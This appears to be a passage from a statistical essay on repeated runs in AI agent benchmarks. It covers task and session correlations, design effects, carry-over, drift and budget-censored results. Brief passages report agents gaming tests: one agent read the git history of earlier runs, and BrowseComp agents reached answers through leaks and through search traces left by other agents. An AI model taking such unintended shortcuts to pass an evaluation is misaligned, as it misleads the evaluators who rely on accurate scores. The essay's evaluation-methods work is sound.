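Another way to express the cost of repeating tasks is to ask how many independent runs would have given the same precision. Take one run of a randomly drawn task. It succeeds with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), which equals τ² + w. Two runs of the same task both succeed with probability equal to the average of p², or μ² + τ². If they were unrelated, this would be μ², so their covariance is τ². Dividing by the variance gives the intraclass correlation for runs grouped by task:

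r = τ² / [μ(1 − μ)]

The variance of an average of n runs is the sum of all n² variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each μ(1 − μ), and n(n − 1) covariances, each rμ(1 − μ). The result is

[μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first bracket is the variance for n independent runs. The second, 1 + (n − 1)r, is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With M tasks, the effective number of runs is

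nM / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In the worked example, r = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. For 100 runs of one task, the design effect is about 64, so the effective number of runs is 1.6. Ten tasks with ten runs each have a design effect of 6.8 and are equivalent to about 15 independent runs. As the number of runs per task (n) grows, the effective number approaches M/r, where M is the number of tasks, so a million runs of one task would still be equivalent to less than 1.6 runs of different tasks.

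Tasks can come in groups too. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a design effect of about 9. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A benchmark of 100 cyberattacks on slight variants of one network could have the same weakness.

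### Intraclass correlations on GAIA and FRAMES

The value of reruns depends on r, and in December 2025 Mustahsan and colleagues published estimates of r for real agents on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, and have three levels of difficulty. FRAMES's questions require combining information from several documents. The researchers ran every model in the main comparison 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and on each of 50 questions chosen at random from the 824 in FRAMES. Another language model, o4-mini, marked the answers.

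The table below shows the results for the two OpenAI models tested with web search on both benchmarks. The within-task variances are derived from the other two columns of estimates.

| Questions | Model | Success rate | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Intraclass correlation (by task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.561 |
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.774 |
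| GAIA Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.06 | 0.662 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.06 | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.304 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.06 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.09 | 0.496 |

On FRAMES, six other setups, including Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, fell between GPT-5's 0.496 and GPT-4o's 0.735.

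GPT-5's score on FRAMES comes from 50 × 64 = 3,200 runs. With a correlation of r = 0.496, the design effect is about 32, so those runs give about as much information about the task population as 100 independent runs. The published 95% interval runs from 68.9% to 85.8%, whereas the pooled binomial formula would give about 75.9% to 78.8%. Mustahsan and colleagues include the pooled formula in their general advice on confidence intervals, but they clearly did not use it for the intervals in their results.

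Even intervals that account for the grouping can be too narrow when there are few tasks, as with the 26 questions in GAIA's Level 3. *Position* (2025), a paper on small benchmarks, argues that intervals based on the central limit theorem, which treats averages as following a bell curve, usually dramatically understate the uncertainty in such cases.

A correlation of 0.7 between runs of the same question isn't evidence that one run influences another. The worked example assumed that runs of a task were independent, and r was still 0.64 because some tasks were easy and others hard. The estimate also depends only on how many of the 64 runs passed on each question, not on their order. A shared cause, such as a bad server that affected every run of one question, could also raise r, but a high r can't distinguish this from a hard question.

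The value of r also depends on the mix of tasks, so it doesn't measure consistency directly. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5's higher r on GAIA Level 3 as a gain in consistency over GPT-4o, but GPT-5's within-task variance was about twice as large. GPT-4o failed nearly all the questions nearly every time, so its results were very consistent but varied little between questions, which lowered its r. Their interpretation holds up better on FRAMES, where GPT-5's lower r does go with more variation within questions. NIST reports a similar contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but results on the table problems were more consistent from run to run and differed more between problems.

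### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Suppose a new task costs no more to run than an old one, and the evaluator can afford B runs in total. Then nM = B, and the variance of the estimate for the task population is

τ²/M + w/B

The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, so it is best to use as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which τ² is five times w. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and 4 runs each than with 10 tasks and 40 runs each. They call a ratio of about five typical, though in their own results τ² was never more than about 3.4 times w. The advice holds at lower ratios too, since the standard error is still 65% lower when τ² and w are equal.

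When no more tasks are available, more runs are the only way to improve precision, and they soon add little. Miller gives an example where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

A new task may also cost far more than a rerun. A realistic simulated network, for instance, presumably takes much more work to build than to attack once more. If creating a task costs c times as much as a run, minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives

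best n = √(c × w/τ²)

In the worked example, w/τ² is 0.5625. The best plan is to run each task 7 or 8 times if a task costs as much as 100 runs, and about 24 times if it costs as much as 1,000 runs.

Miller advises evaluators against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce variance. Consider true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong, which raises τ² to 1/4 and lowers w to 0. The variance from a single run per question is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 further runs can't reduce it.

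### Estimating the spread of success probabilities from a few runs

All these calculations need τ², but the variance of the observed success rates overestimates it. If every task had p = 0.5, the observed rates over five runs could still range from 0 to 1, and the tasks would seem to differ in difficulty. The variance of the observed rates is on average τ² + w/n, so an evaluator has to subtract an estimate of w/n to estimate τ². Mustahsan and colleagues didn't make this correction, which probably explains why their estimate of r for GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3 fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64.

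Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate the whole distribution of success probabilities. They start from the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). When both parameters are large, the curve is a narrow hump, and when both are below 1 it is U-shaped, with most tasks either very easy or very hard. If each task's p comes from a beta distribution and its runs are then independent, the probability of c passes in n runs is

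P(c) = C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n − c) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. This formula averages the binomial probability over every possible p. Maximum likelihood then picks the a and b that make the observed counts across all the tasks most probable. The fitted curve separates the two kinds of variation, since the intraclass correlation by task is 1/(a + b + 1).

A single beta curve can't have two peaks in the middle of the range, so Tironi and colleagues allow a beta mixture, a weighted sum of up to four beta curves. They choose the number of curves with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The fitted mixture gives an estimate of pass@k or pass^k for any k, including k larger than the number of runs.

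They tested the method on 104 pairings of a model with a benchmark, each with 80 runs per task. They fitted the mixture to 5 of those runs, used it to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 runs. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the mean error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for putting each task's observed rate into the formulas. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the mixture reduced the error from 12.9 points to 4.8. When k was no larger than the number of runs, directly counting groups of runs was more accurate than the mixture.

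This success depends partly on real tasks having fairly smooth distributions of difficulty, because Singh and Singh's limit on extrapolation still applies. With two runs per task, the beta curve with a = b = 0.28 would produce the same counts on average as the worked example's population, but pass^10 is 26% for the curve and 17% for the population. More runs per task would reveal the difference, and a mixture fitted to them could have one hump near 0.1 and another near 0.9.

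The method does not make up for a lack of tasks either. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its 95% intervals for 60-run predictions were 25 to 30 points wide because they included the uncertainty from having so few tasks. The method also assumes that runs are independent given the task.

Official bodies recommend related models. Keller and colleagues fit generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. These regressions estimate an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. AISI's *HiBayES* is a framework for hierarchical models of this kind, intended for both question-and-answer benchmarks and advanced evaluations.

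### When one task is the target

This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know about one task. If an agent's job is to file the same report every night, what matters is p for that report, and ten reruns give ten pieces of evidence about it. The same is true of some dangerous capabilities. AISI needed only one simulated network, "The Last Ones", to find out whether Mythos Preview could take it over and how often. Hurlbert likewise calls placing eight bags at one spot "satisfactory as far as it goes".

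Defenders of this narrower claim can also object that the larger population of tasks may not exist. Benchmark authors rarely draw tasks at random but pick ones that are interesting or easy to grade, and there is no list of all the tasks they could have picked. Miller describes the super-population as hypothetical, and Milletarì and Kundu call random draws "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee of benchmark construction". If the tasks are unrepresentative, the wider margin of error is also wrong, and extra runs won't correct it. A result for the fixed benchmark at least describes a known set of tasks.

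But a security official who reads AISI's result presumably wants to know about real networks, not just the simulated one. For that purpose τ² matters, and it can't be estimated from one task. Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, ten independent runs on one randomly chosen network could provide as much information as runs on ten different networks or as little as a single run, and a result of 3 out of 10 doesn't narrow that range.

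## The case that reruns share causes and so are not independent

Runs of one task are independent, given the task's success probability, only if nothing else they share affects their outcomes. Ten runs may share a server, a disk, a software release or an hour of heavy traffic, and any of these could make them succeed or fail together.

Shared causes can affect results in different ways, though accounts of them tend to treat them all alike. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that correlated errors can make estimates of uncertainty too small "even when point estimates remain usable". This applies to ten runs on one bad server. But a broken grader makes the estimate wrong and leaves the margin of error correct, while a software update halfway through the runs can make the margin too wide.

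### Four faults and their effect on the count

The simplest fault is one that stays the same in every run, such as a grader that rejects a correct answer. The runs remain IID and the binomial formula still applies, but p is now the chance of succeeding despite the fault. In the earlier example, runs succeed with probability 0.9 on a good server and 0.3 on a bad one. If a configuration error sends every run to the bad server, the number of successes in 10 runs averages 3, with a binomial standard deviation of 1.45. More runs would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

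A condition that varies between sessions but not within them has a different effect. (A session is a block of runs made under shared conditions, such as the same afternoon or the same machine.) Suppose the service picks one of the two servers at random at the start of a session and sends all ten runs there. The count still averages 6, as it did when each run drew its own server. But p is now either 0.9 or 0.3 for the whole session, and the law of total variance gives

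variance of the count = average of 10p(1 − p) + variance of 10p = 1.5 + 9 = 10.5

The standard deviation rises from 1.55 to 3.24. The variance of 10.5 is 4.4 times the binomial variance of 2.4. This ratio is the design effect, and it means the ten runs estimate the service's average success rate as precisely as 2.3 independent runs would. The intraclass correlation by session is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375.

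As with the bag of bent coins, the runs are IID given the server that the session got. The correlation matters only when using these runs to draw conclusions about other sessions.

Carry-over happens when one run changes something that a later run uses. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success from a clean start, but its first success leaves behind a solution file that raises the chance to 90% in every later run. Over ten runs it averages 7.1 successes, compared with 3 if every run started clean. The standard deviation is 2.4, while the binomial formula gives 1.4 for the same average. The runs are not even exchangeable, because in the first two runs a failure followed by a success is seven times as likely as a success followed by a failure. Carry-over can also lower the count. If an agent buys the last item in a simulated shop and nobody restocks it, every later run fails.

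Drift is a change in p over time that does not depend on earlier results. The runs stay independent but are no longer identically distributed. If run i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the average of these probabilities is p̄, the variance of the count is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance at the average probability, and the second can only reduce it. With five runs on the good server followed by five on the bad one, the standard deviation is 1.22, as calculated earlier. But the eleventh run will have a 30% chance of success, not the 60% average of the first ten.

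| What happens over ten runs | Fault | Average count | Standard deviation | Binomial formula at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run gets the bad server | Constant flaw | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| One server, drawn at random, handles all ten | Session condition | 6 | 3.24 | 1.55 |
| The first success raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 | Carry-over | 7.1 | 2.41 | 1.44 |
| Five runs on the good server, then five on the bad one | Drift | 6 | 1.22 | 1.55 |

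The distinction between drift and a session condition depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation. If an evaluator has runs from before and after an update on a known date, the update is a fixed event for that evaluator. For a reader who wonders what results the runs would have given in a different week, the state of the software during the week of the runs is another condition they shared.

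### The beta-binomial model

Real sessions probably come in more than two kinds. Tironi and colleagues start from the beta-binomial model for tasks, and the same model works for sessions if each session has its own p, drawn from a beta distribution.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, justify this picture with de Finetti's theorem. If runs are exchangeable and could in principle continue forever, they behave as though a hidden success rate were drawn once and a coin with that bias were then tossed for each run. Such runs therefore can't be negatively correlated. The theorem doesn't specify the distribution of the hidden rate, and the beta distribution is just a convenient choice.

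If the mean success rate is m and the intraclass correlation by session is r, the beta distribution has shape parameters m(1 − r)/r and (1 − m)(1 − r)/r. In the two-server example, m = 0.6 and r = 0.375, so the parameters are 1 and 2/3. The table compares some of the resulting probabilities.

| Successes in 10 runs | New server for each run (binomial) | One of two servers per session | Beta-binomial |
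|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17.4% | 18.4% |

A perfect score is very unlikely if each run draws its own server, but it happens in more than one session in six if the runs share one. The last two columns have the same mean and standard deviation but differ considerably at 0, 3 and 6 successes, so an evaluator who knew the exact correlation between runs would still have to guess the shape of the distribution.

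### Sessions and tasks together

Runs in a benchmark can be alike because they attempt the same task and also because they share a session. For one run of a randomly chosen task, differences in difficulty account for a share r_task of the variance, where r_task is the intraclass correlation by task when runs come from separate sessions. The rest, a share of 1 − r_task, is variation within tasks. If two runs of a task share a session, they also have a fraction r_session of that remaining variation in common, so their total correlation is

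r = r_task + (1 − r_task) × r_session

The earlier population of easy and hard tasks had r_task = 0.64. With r_session = 0.375, the total correlation is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.375, or 0.775. An evaluator who runs each task in only one session can't separate the task's contribution from the session's.

Bay and Yearick derive the same formula and check it on a public log in which the small open model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. They estimate the correlation by task at 0.402 and the correlation by session, within a task, at 0.0007. The formula combines these into 0.402, and a direct estimate from runs in the same session gives 0.401. This check is weaker than it looks because, with a session correlation so close to zero, the formula reduces to little more than r = r_task.

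The formula also assumes that session conditions vary independently from task to task. If conditions on one afternoon lower scores across a whole benchmark, runs of different tasks are correlated too, and adding tasks doesn't average out the shared error. Suppose half of all days raise the average score by 3 points and the other half lower it by 3. An evaluation done in a single day then has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many tasks it includes. Anthropic's engineers make a similar point about infrastructure differences, which they say "stack on top of" the 1 to 2 points that binomial intervals already span.

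### Constant flaws in graders, file paths and memory limits

Some of the largest documented errors come from flaws that are the same in every run, which don't make the runs dependent. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. The guide also mentions tasks by the evaluation group METR that told agents to reach a stated score. The grader required them to exceed that score, which penalized models that followed the instructions.

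Rerunning a broken task can't fix it, though a very lopsided count of successes and failures may show that it is broken. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model never succeeds in 100 runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

A flaw can also come from a detail that nobody considered part of the test. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes an experiment on which cloud provider an agent chooses when the prompt doesn't name one. The files belonged to a user called "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the experimenters could not tell whether it would have done so without the name in the paths. Every rerun with that user name would have had the same problem.

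Anthropic's infrastructure study shows how much a setting held constant across runs can affect results. The engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. Under the strictest setting, the system killed any run that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, while the loosest had no cap. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap.

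Changes in success rates stayed within the noise up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised success rates by almost 4, because agents could now install large packages or run memory-intensive tests. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

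Within each setting the cap was the same for every run, so the 6-point gap between the strictest and loosest settings is not evidence that runs were correlated. Anthropic's guide does not separate fixed limits from varying ones when it says that runs which fail because of a common limitation, such as limited memory, "are not independent because they're affected by the same factor". A fixed cap affects every run in the way that the difficulty of the task does. The runs become dependent if the available memory varies and several of them share the same shortage, or if they share one machine and one run uses so much of its resources that the others run short.

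### Conditions that last for a session

Time of day is a better candidate for a session condition. In the same infrastructure study, Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with it, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. They call the observation anecdotal and have not formally measured the effect.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tried to measure one such cause in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*. From August to October 2025, they sent the same physics question to a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours and collected 6,930 answers. The question had four options, and each correct decision to select or reject an option earned a quarter of a point. The average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260 between answers.

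Tschisgale and Wulff found no steady trend, but they found six cycles in the scores, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together, the cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 between the lowest and highest points. The researchers suggest that providers may economize when servers are busy, though they did not test this explanation.

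The reported numbers make a shared cause of that size doubtful. If the ten answers in each block were independent, the variance of their average would be 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The six cycles have a combined power of 0.0014, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the actual variance was about 0.0069. The block averages therefore varied almost exactly as much as they would if the answers were independent, so any real cycle could have added little variance. The analysis also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would appear significant in pure noise.

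Faulty servers are a more concrete example of a shared cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, each affecting only some requests. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic, that rose to 16% in the worst hour.

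The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. An agent sends many requests during a run, so the routing of the first one could determine the quality of the whole run. Stickiness alone leaves the runs IID, as long as each run is routed independently. Runs would be correlated if all of a customer's conversations stuck to the same server, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. The rise from 0.8% to 16% is clearer evidence of a shared cause, because runs made in the same hour had the same risk of being misrouted.

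A second bug, in the compiler for Google's chips, could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as the batch size and which operations had just run. Such a bug lowers p, but it correlates runs only if the conditions that trigger it persist from one run to the next.

In the same post, Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its engineers' remark about pass rates is consistent with this, since a slow response can push a run past its time limit even when the model is unchanged.

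*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar investigation of OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex. It reports that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware in its fleet, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed those machines. One of these machines would have been a session condition if all of an evaluator's runs had landed on it, but a source of ordinary variation if the runs had landed on machines at random.

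The choice of provider can also introduce flaws that reruns share. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmarks, tested open models through several providers and found that some cut responses off below the advertised length. Another provider never received the requested reasoning setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels. Such a flaw is constant if the evaluator stays with one provider, but it is a session condition if the evaluator's software switches providers between batches. Epoch AI also ran into rate-limit errors, which it scored as failures if they persisted after up to three retries. Runs launched at the same time could cause these errors in each other by using up a shared allowance.

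### Carry-over through files, caches and the open web

Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can cause correlated failures when runs don't start from a clean environment. Leftover files and cached data let one run affect the next. For example, a half-finished installation may break the next run, and a cached answer may help it. Exhausted resources also carry over if an earlier run used them up.

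The clearest case is the earlier one, where Claude read the git history from previous runs. This is a real instance of the solution-file example, and it would tend to inflate both the average and the spread. Anthropic does not report how many runs it affected or by how much.

Starting each run in a clean container doesn't remove traces that earlier runs left outside it. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the open web, and in March 2026 Anthropic reported that agents taking the test had left traces there. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search query. When an agent searched such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, the wording of its query became part of a public web address that later agents could find. One agent correctly concluded that other agents had already run searches for the same question.

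These pages can affect later runs even if they don't contain the answer, because a query can reveal how an earlier agent broke the question down or which candidate it was checking. Agents given the same question will probably search for similar things, so they are likely to come across each other's traces. The traces build up with each evaluation, and blocking particular addresses did not fully solve the problem.

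But a trace may not help the agent that finds it. The agent might learn only that others had been there, or follow an earlier agent's wrong guess. No published figure shows how much the traces changed the success rate. A correction to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some idea of scale for ordinary leaks, where agents reached BrowseComp answers in ways the test did not intend. An improved check flagged 11 such solutions in the multi-agent results. With the leaks blocked, the system still solved 8 of those 11 problems, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

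### Drift while the model's name stays the same

Commercial agents can change during an evaluation even if the evaluator always selects the same model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in the spring of 2026 affected its coding agent, Claude Code, but not the API through which developers use the models directly:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
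- On March 26, an update introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in conversations that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short, which it removed on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

An evaluator who made five runs of Claude Code on April 15 and five on April 17 would have tested two configurations under one model name. The change in reasoning effort and the new instruction are clear cases of drift. The deletion bug is a less clear case, because it affected only runs that had sat idle for an hour, perhaps while waiting for a slow program.

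Such changes have little effect on the spread of a small count. If p drops from 0.50 to 0.47 halfway through ten runs, the variance of the count is only about 0.1% below the binomial figure. Drift mostly makes it harder to say which version the result describes, since the average covers a mixture of versions that nobody may ever use again.

Microsoft warns that extensions and command-line agents also update automatically, so scores can shift within days with no visible change. It recommends fixing tool versions in containers and publishing the operating system, model, agent and tool versions with every result. These steps give evaluators a record to check when scores shift, but they don't stop a provider from changing a hosted model without notice.

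### What precautions can remove

Defenders of the binomial formula can reply that most of these faults are avoidable. Resetting the environment prevents carry-over through files, and sealing it also prevents carry-over through the open web. A developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, though Anthropic says that outside evaluators can't easily do the same. For public results, it suggests running evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

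Spreading the runs out works well because a condition they would otherwise share then varies from run to run. The table shows the effect in the two-server example, where each new session gets a server at random.

| How the ten runs are divided | Design effect | Standard deviation of the count | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session of 10 | 4.4 | 3.24 | 2.3 |
| 2 sessions of 5 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 4.0 |
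| 5 sessions of 2 | 1.4 | 1.82 | 7.3 |
| 10 sessions of 1 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 10 |

With one run per session, the binomial formula is exact again. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing runs evenly over a full week. This increases exposure to drift, because an update is more likely during a week than during an afternoon. An evaluator comparing two models can limit both problems by alternating runs between the models, so that a bad afternoon or an update is likely to affect both counts.

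The other reply is that documenting a shared cause does not show how large the correlation is. The servers in the example differ by 60 percentage points, which is extreme. If good and bad sessions are equally likely, with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation between runs in the same session is 0.01. The design effect for ten runs is then 1.09, which widens the margin of error by about 4%. With success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the margin widens by about 35%.

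Real incidents may fall at the low end. Under the harsh assumption that every run misrouted by Anthropic's bug fails while the others succeed 60% of the time, the success probability would be 0.595 when the bug affected 0.8% of runs and 0.504 in the worst hour. Even if half of all sessions took place in such an hour, the design effect for ten runs would be only 1.08. Tibo reports no single large problem behind the complaints about Codex, and estimates that a bug in how the system picked tokens affected fewer than 0.25% of user sessions.

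Independent runs also produce a spread in scores, so a large spread doesn't prove that the runs share a cause. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, but these ranges alone don't measure correlation between runs.

Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.0007, which would raise the variance of a ten-run count by less than 1%. But their model answered mathematics questions without tools, websites or a simulated network. Their result therefore supports independence for a fixed model sampling its own text, but most of the shared causes that concern agent testers were absent from the experiment.

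An effect that is small on average can also be large on particular tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Anthropic's engineers found that, under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before these agents start writing their solutions. If the available memory varied from day to day, ten runs of that task could all fail on one day and mostly succeed on the next, while the average over the whole benchmark hardly changed.

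## The case that a success rate is the wrong summary

If an evaluator removes every shared cause, ten runs of a task are independent, and the binomial formula gives the right margin of error for the success rate. Critics can accept this and still object that the success rate is the wrong thing to report. A reader may want to know whether the system can do the task at all, how far the failed runs got, or whether the passes were valid, and can't learn any of this from "3 of 10".

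### What one success establishes

AISI's headline result was that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve "The Last Ones" from start to finish. One valid success establishes this, so the model's seven failures in ten runs do not weaken the claim. Dependence between runs does not weaken it either, because the model would still have completed the attack even if all ten runs had shared one unusually fast server.

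Failures are weaker evidence of inability. In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control technology. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures were evidence about one checkpoint under one budget, not about a lasting limit on the model.

A single success can also be a fluke. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. Completing a 32-step network attack by luck seems far less likely, but many benchmark tasks fall in between. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, guard against flukes by counting a task as "unlocked" only if a model solves it in at least two independent runs. They call the share of unlocked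 tasks the model's reach, and the share of successful runs on those tasks its reliability. A model that solves the same half of the tasks in every run has the same 50% success rate as one that solves each task in half of its runs, but the first has lower reach and higher reliability.

Whether a task meets the two-success rule still depends on its success rate, however. With five independent runs per task, a task with p = 0.3 meets the rule only 47% of the time, and one with p = 0.1 only 8% of the time. The rule also inflates measured reliability because it drops tasks with unlucky runs. Tasks with p = 0.3 that meet the rule will show an average success rate of 48%.

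### Failures that come from the budget

A failed run might have succeeded with a larger budget. AISI stopped each run of "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens, and reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and that its progress was still rising at the limit. If the three successful runs each completed all 32 steps, the seven failures averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished but averaged 16 steps. Its pass count would also have been zero if every run had failed at the first step.

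Some failures come purely from the token budget. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six cyber tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

In other tests, a larger budget hardly matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared results at typical published budgets with results at much larger ones, averaging over six models:

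| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

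Part of the gain may come from extra guesses. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

The evidence on "The Last Ones" is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's average progress leveled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number of steps but short of completion. In its post on that checkpoint, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond the token limit, especially for recent models. Neither publication separates the failed runs that were stuck from those that were still advancing.

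An evaluator can check how often the time limit matters by counting the runs that reach it. In *MorpheusAI* (2026), a test of agents that build virtual tissue models, only 4 of 225 runs with one model reached the four-hour limit, and none of 375 did with another. By contrast, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) set limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes on four scientific tasks in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, and about 19% of their 8,640 main runs never submitted an answer. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished some of the five runs but not others.

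Wiedmann and colleagues found that, for the small and medium models, longer time limits raised the share of finished runs but lowered their average score. They suggest that a weak agent with extra time may continue with a bad approach until it has something to submit.

### Time to success

An evaluator can record how much budget a run had used when it succeeded, rather than just whether it succeeded. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines the time to success, T, as the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task, with T infinite if it never does. A run that stops at a limit C without succeeding shows only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call this observation right-censored and treat it the same way as a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

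Let F(b) be the probability that a run succeeds within budget b. A pass count estimates F(C), a single point on this curve. The result of 3 in 10 estimates F at 100 million tokens. If the three successes had come after 40, 70 and 90 million tokens, the same runs would also give estimates of 10% at 50 million and 20% at 75 million, but no direct estimate at 200 million.

When every run has the same limit, the evaluator can calculate each estimate directly from the counts. Unequal limits need more care. For three of the older models on "The Last Ones", for example, AISI has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Suppose five runs have a limit of 10 million tokens and five have a limit of 100 million. All the short runs fail, while one long run succeeds before 10 million tokens and two more succeed later. The raw count is 3 successes in 10 runs, but using it as the success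 rate at 100 million tokens would treat the short runs as if they had failed at that limit.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each run only for the part of the budget it covered. Nine of the ten runs had not succeeded by 10 million tokens. Of the four that continued, two had not succeeded by 100 million. The estimated chance of no success by 100 million tokens is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate of F is 55%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents, though it measures the time until an agent ends an episode by making a claim, not until it succeeds.

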